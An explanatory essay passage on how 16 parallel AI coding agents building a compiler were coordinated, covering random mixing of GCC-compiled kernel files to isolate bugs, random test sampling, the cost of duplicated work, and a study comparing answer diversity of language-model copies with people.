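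The locks couldn't solve this because they direct an agent to another problem only if it can see one. Carlini solved it by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. Each agent compiled a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agent knew that the files compiled with the new compiler contained no bug. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling more of the files with GCC. Different agents therefore found different bugs in different files and could work on them at the same time. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

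Choosing at random reduces duplicated work among these agents, as it did among the searchers who couldn't talk. If 100 bugs are left and each of the 16 agents picks one at random, they will be working on about 15 different bugs. With 16 bugs left, they will be working on about 10, and the locks can then separate agents that picked the same bug. Carlini used the same idea for testing. To save time, each agent ran a different random 1% or 10% of the tests. If 16 agents each run 10%, together they will cover about 81% of the tests in each round.

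Carlini does not report how long the agents were stuck, so the cost is hard to judge. An average session cost about $10. If all 16 agents spent one session each on the same bug, about $150 of the $160 was redundant, unless some of them failed to fix it. Some duplication remained after this problem was solved, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code. Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

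It is also unclear what the agents should be compared with. Compared with a coordinator who knew about every bug in the compiler and gave each agent a different one, 15 of the 16 agents were redundant. But nobody knew about the other bugs yet, so a coordinating agent with the same information as the rest could only have told 15 of them to wait, which would have saved money without finishing the compiler any sooner. The large gain came from Carlini's new test, the mixed kernels, which revealed the other bugs. Carlini was in effect a part-time coordinator, since he designed the tests and gave some agents special roles. He did not run a second team with a coordinating agent, or one without locks, so the effect of either change is unknown.

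Ballestero and colleagues asked copies of a language model to give different answers in a far simpler task, and compared them with people. The copies matched as often as if each had picked at random from fewer than four options, while pairs of people matched as often as if they had picked from 25. If 16 agents chose at random from four bugs, at least 12 of them would be redundant, compared with about four if they chose from 25. Agents working on real code may do better because they have locks, test results and different files in front of them, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better.
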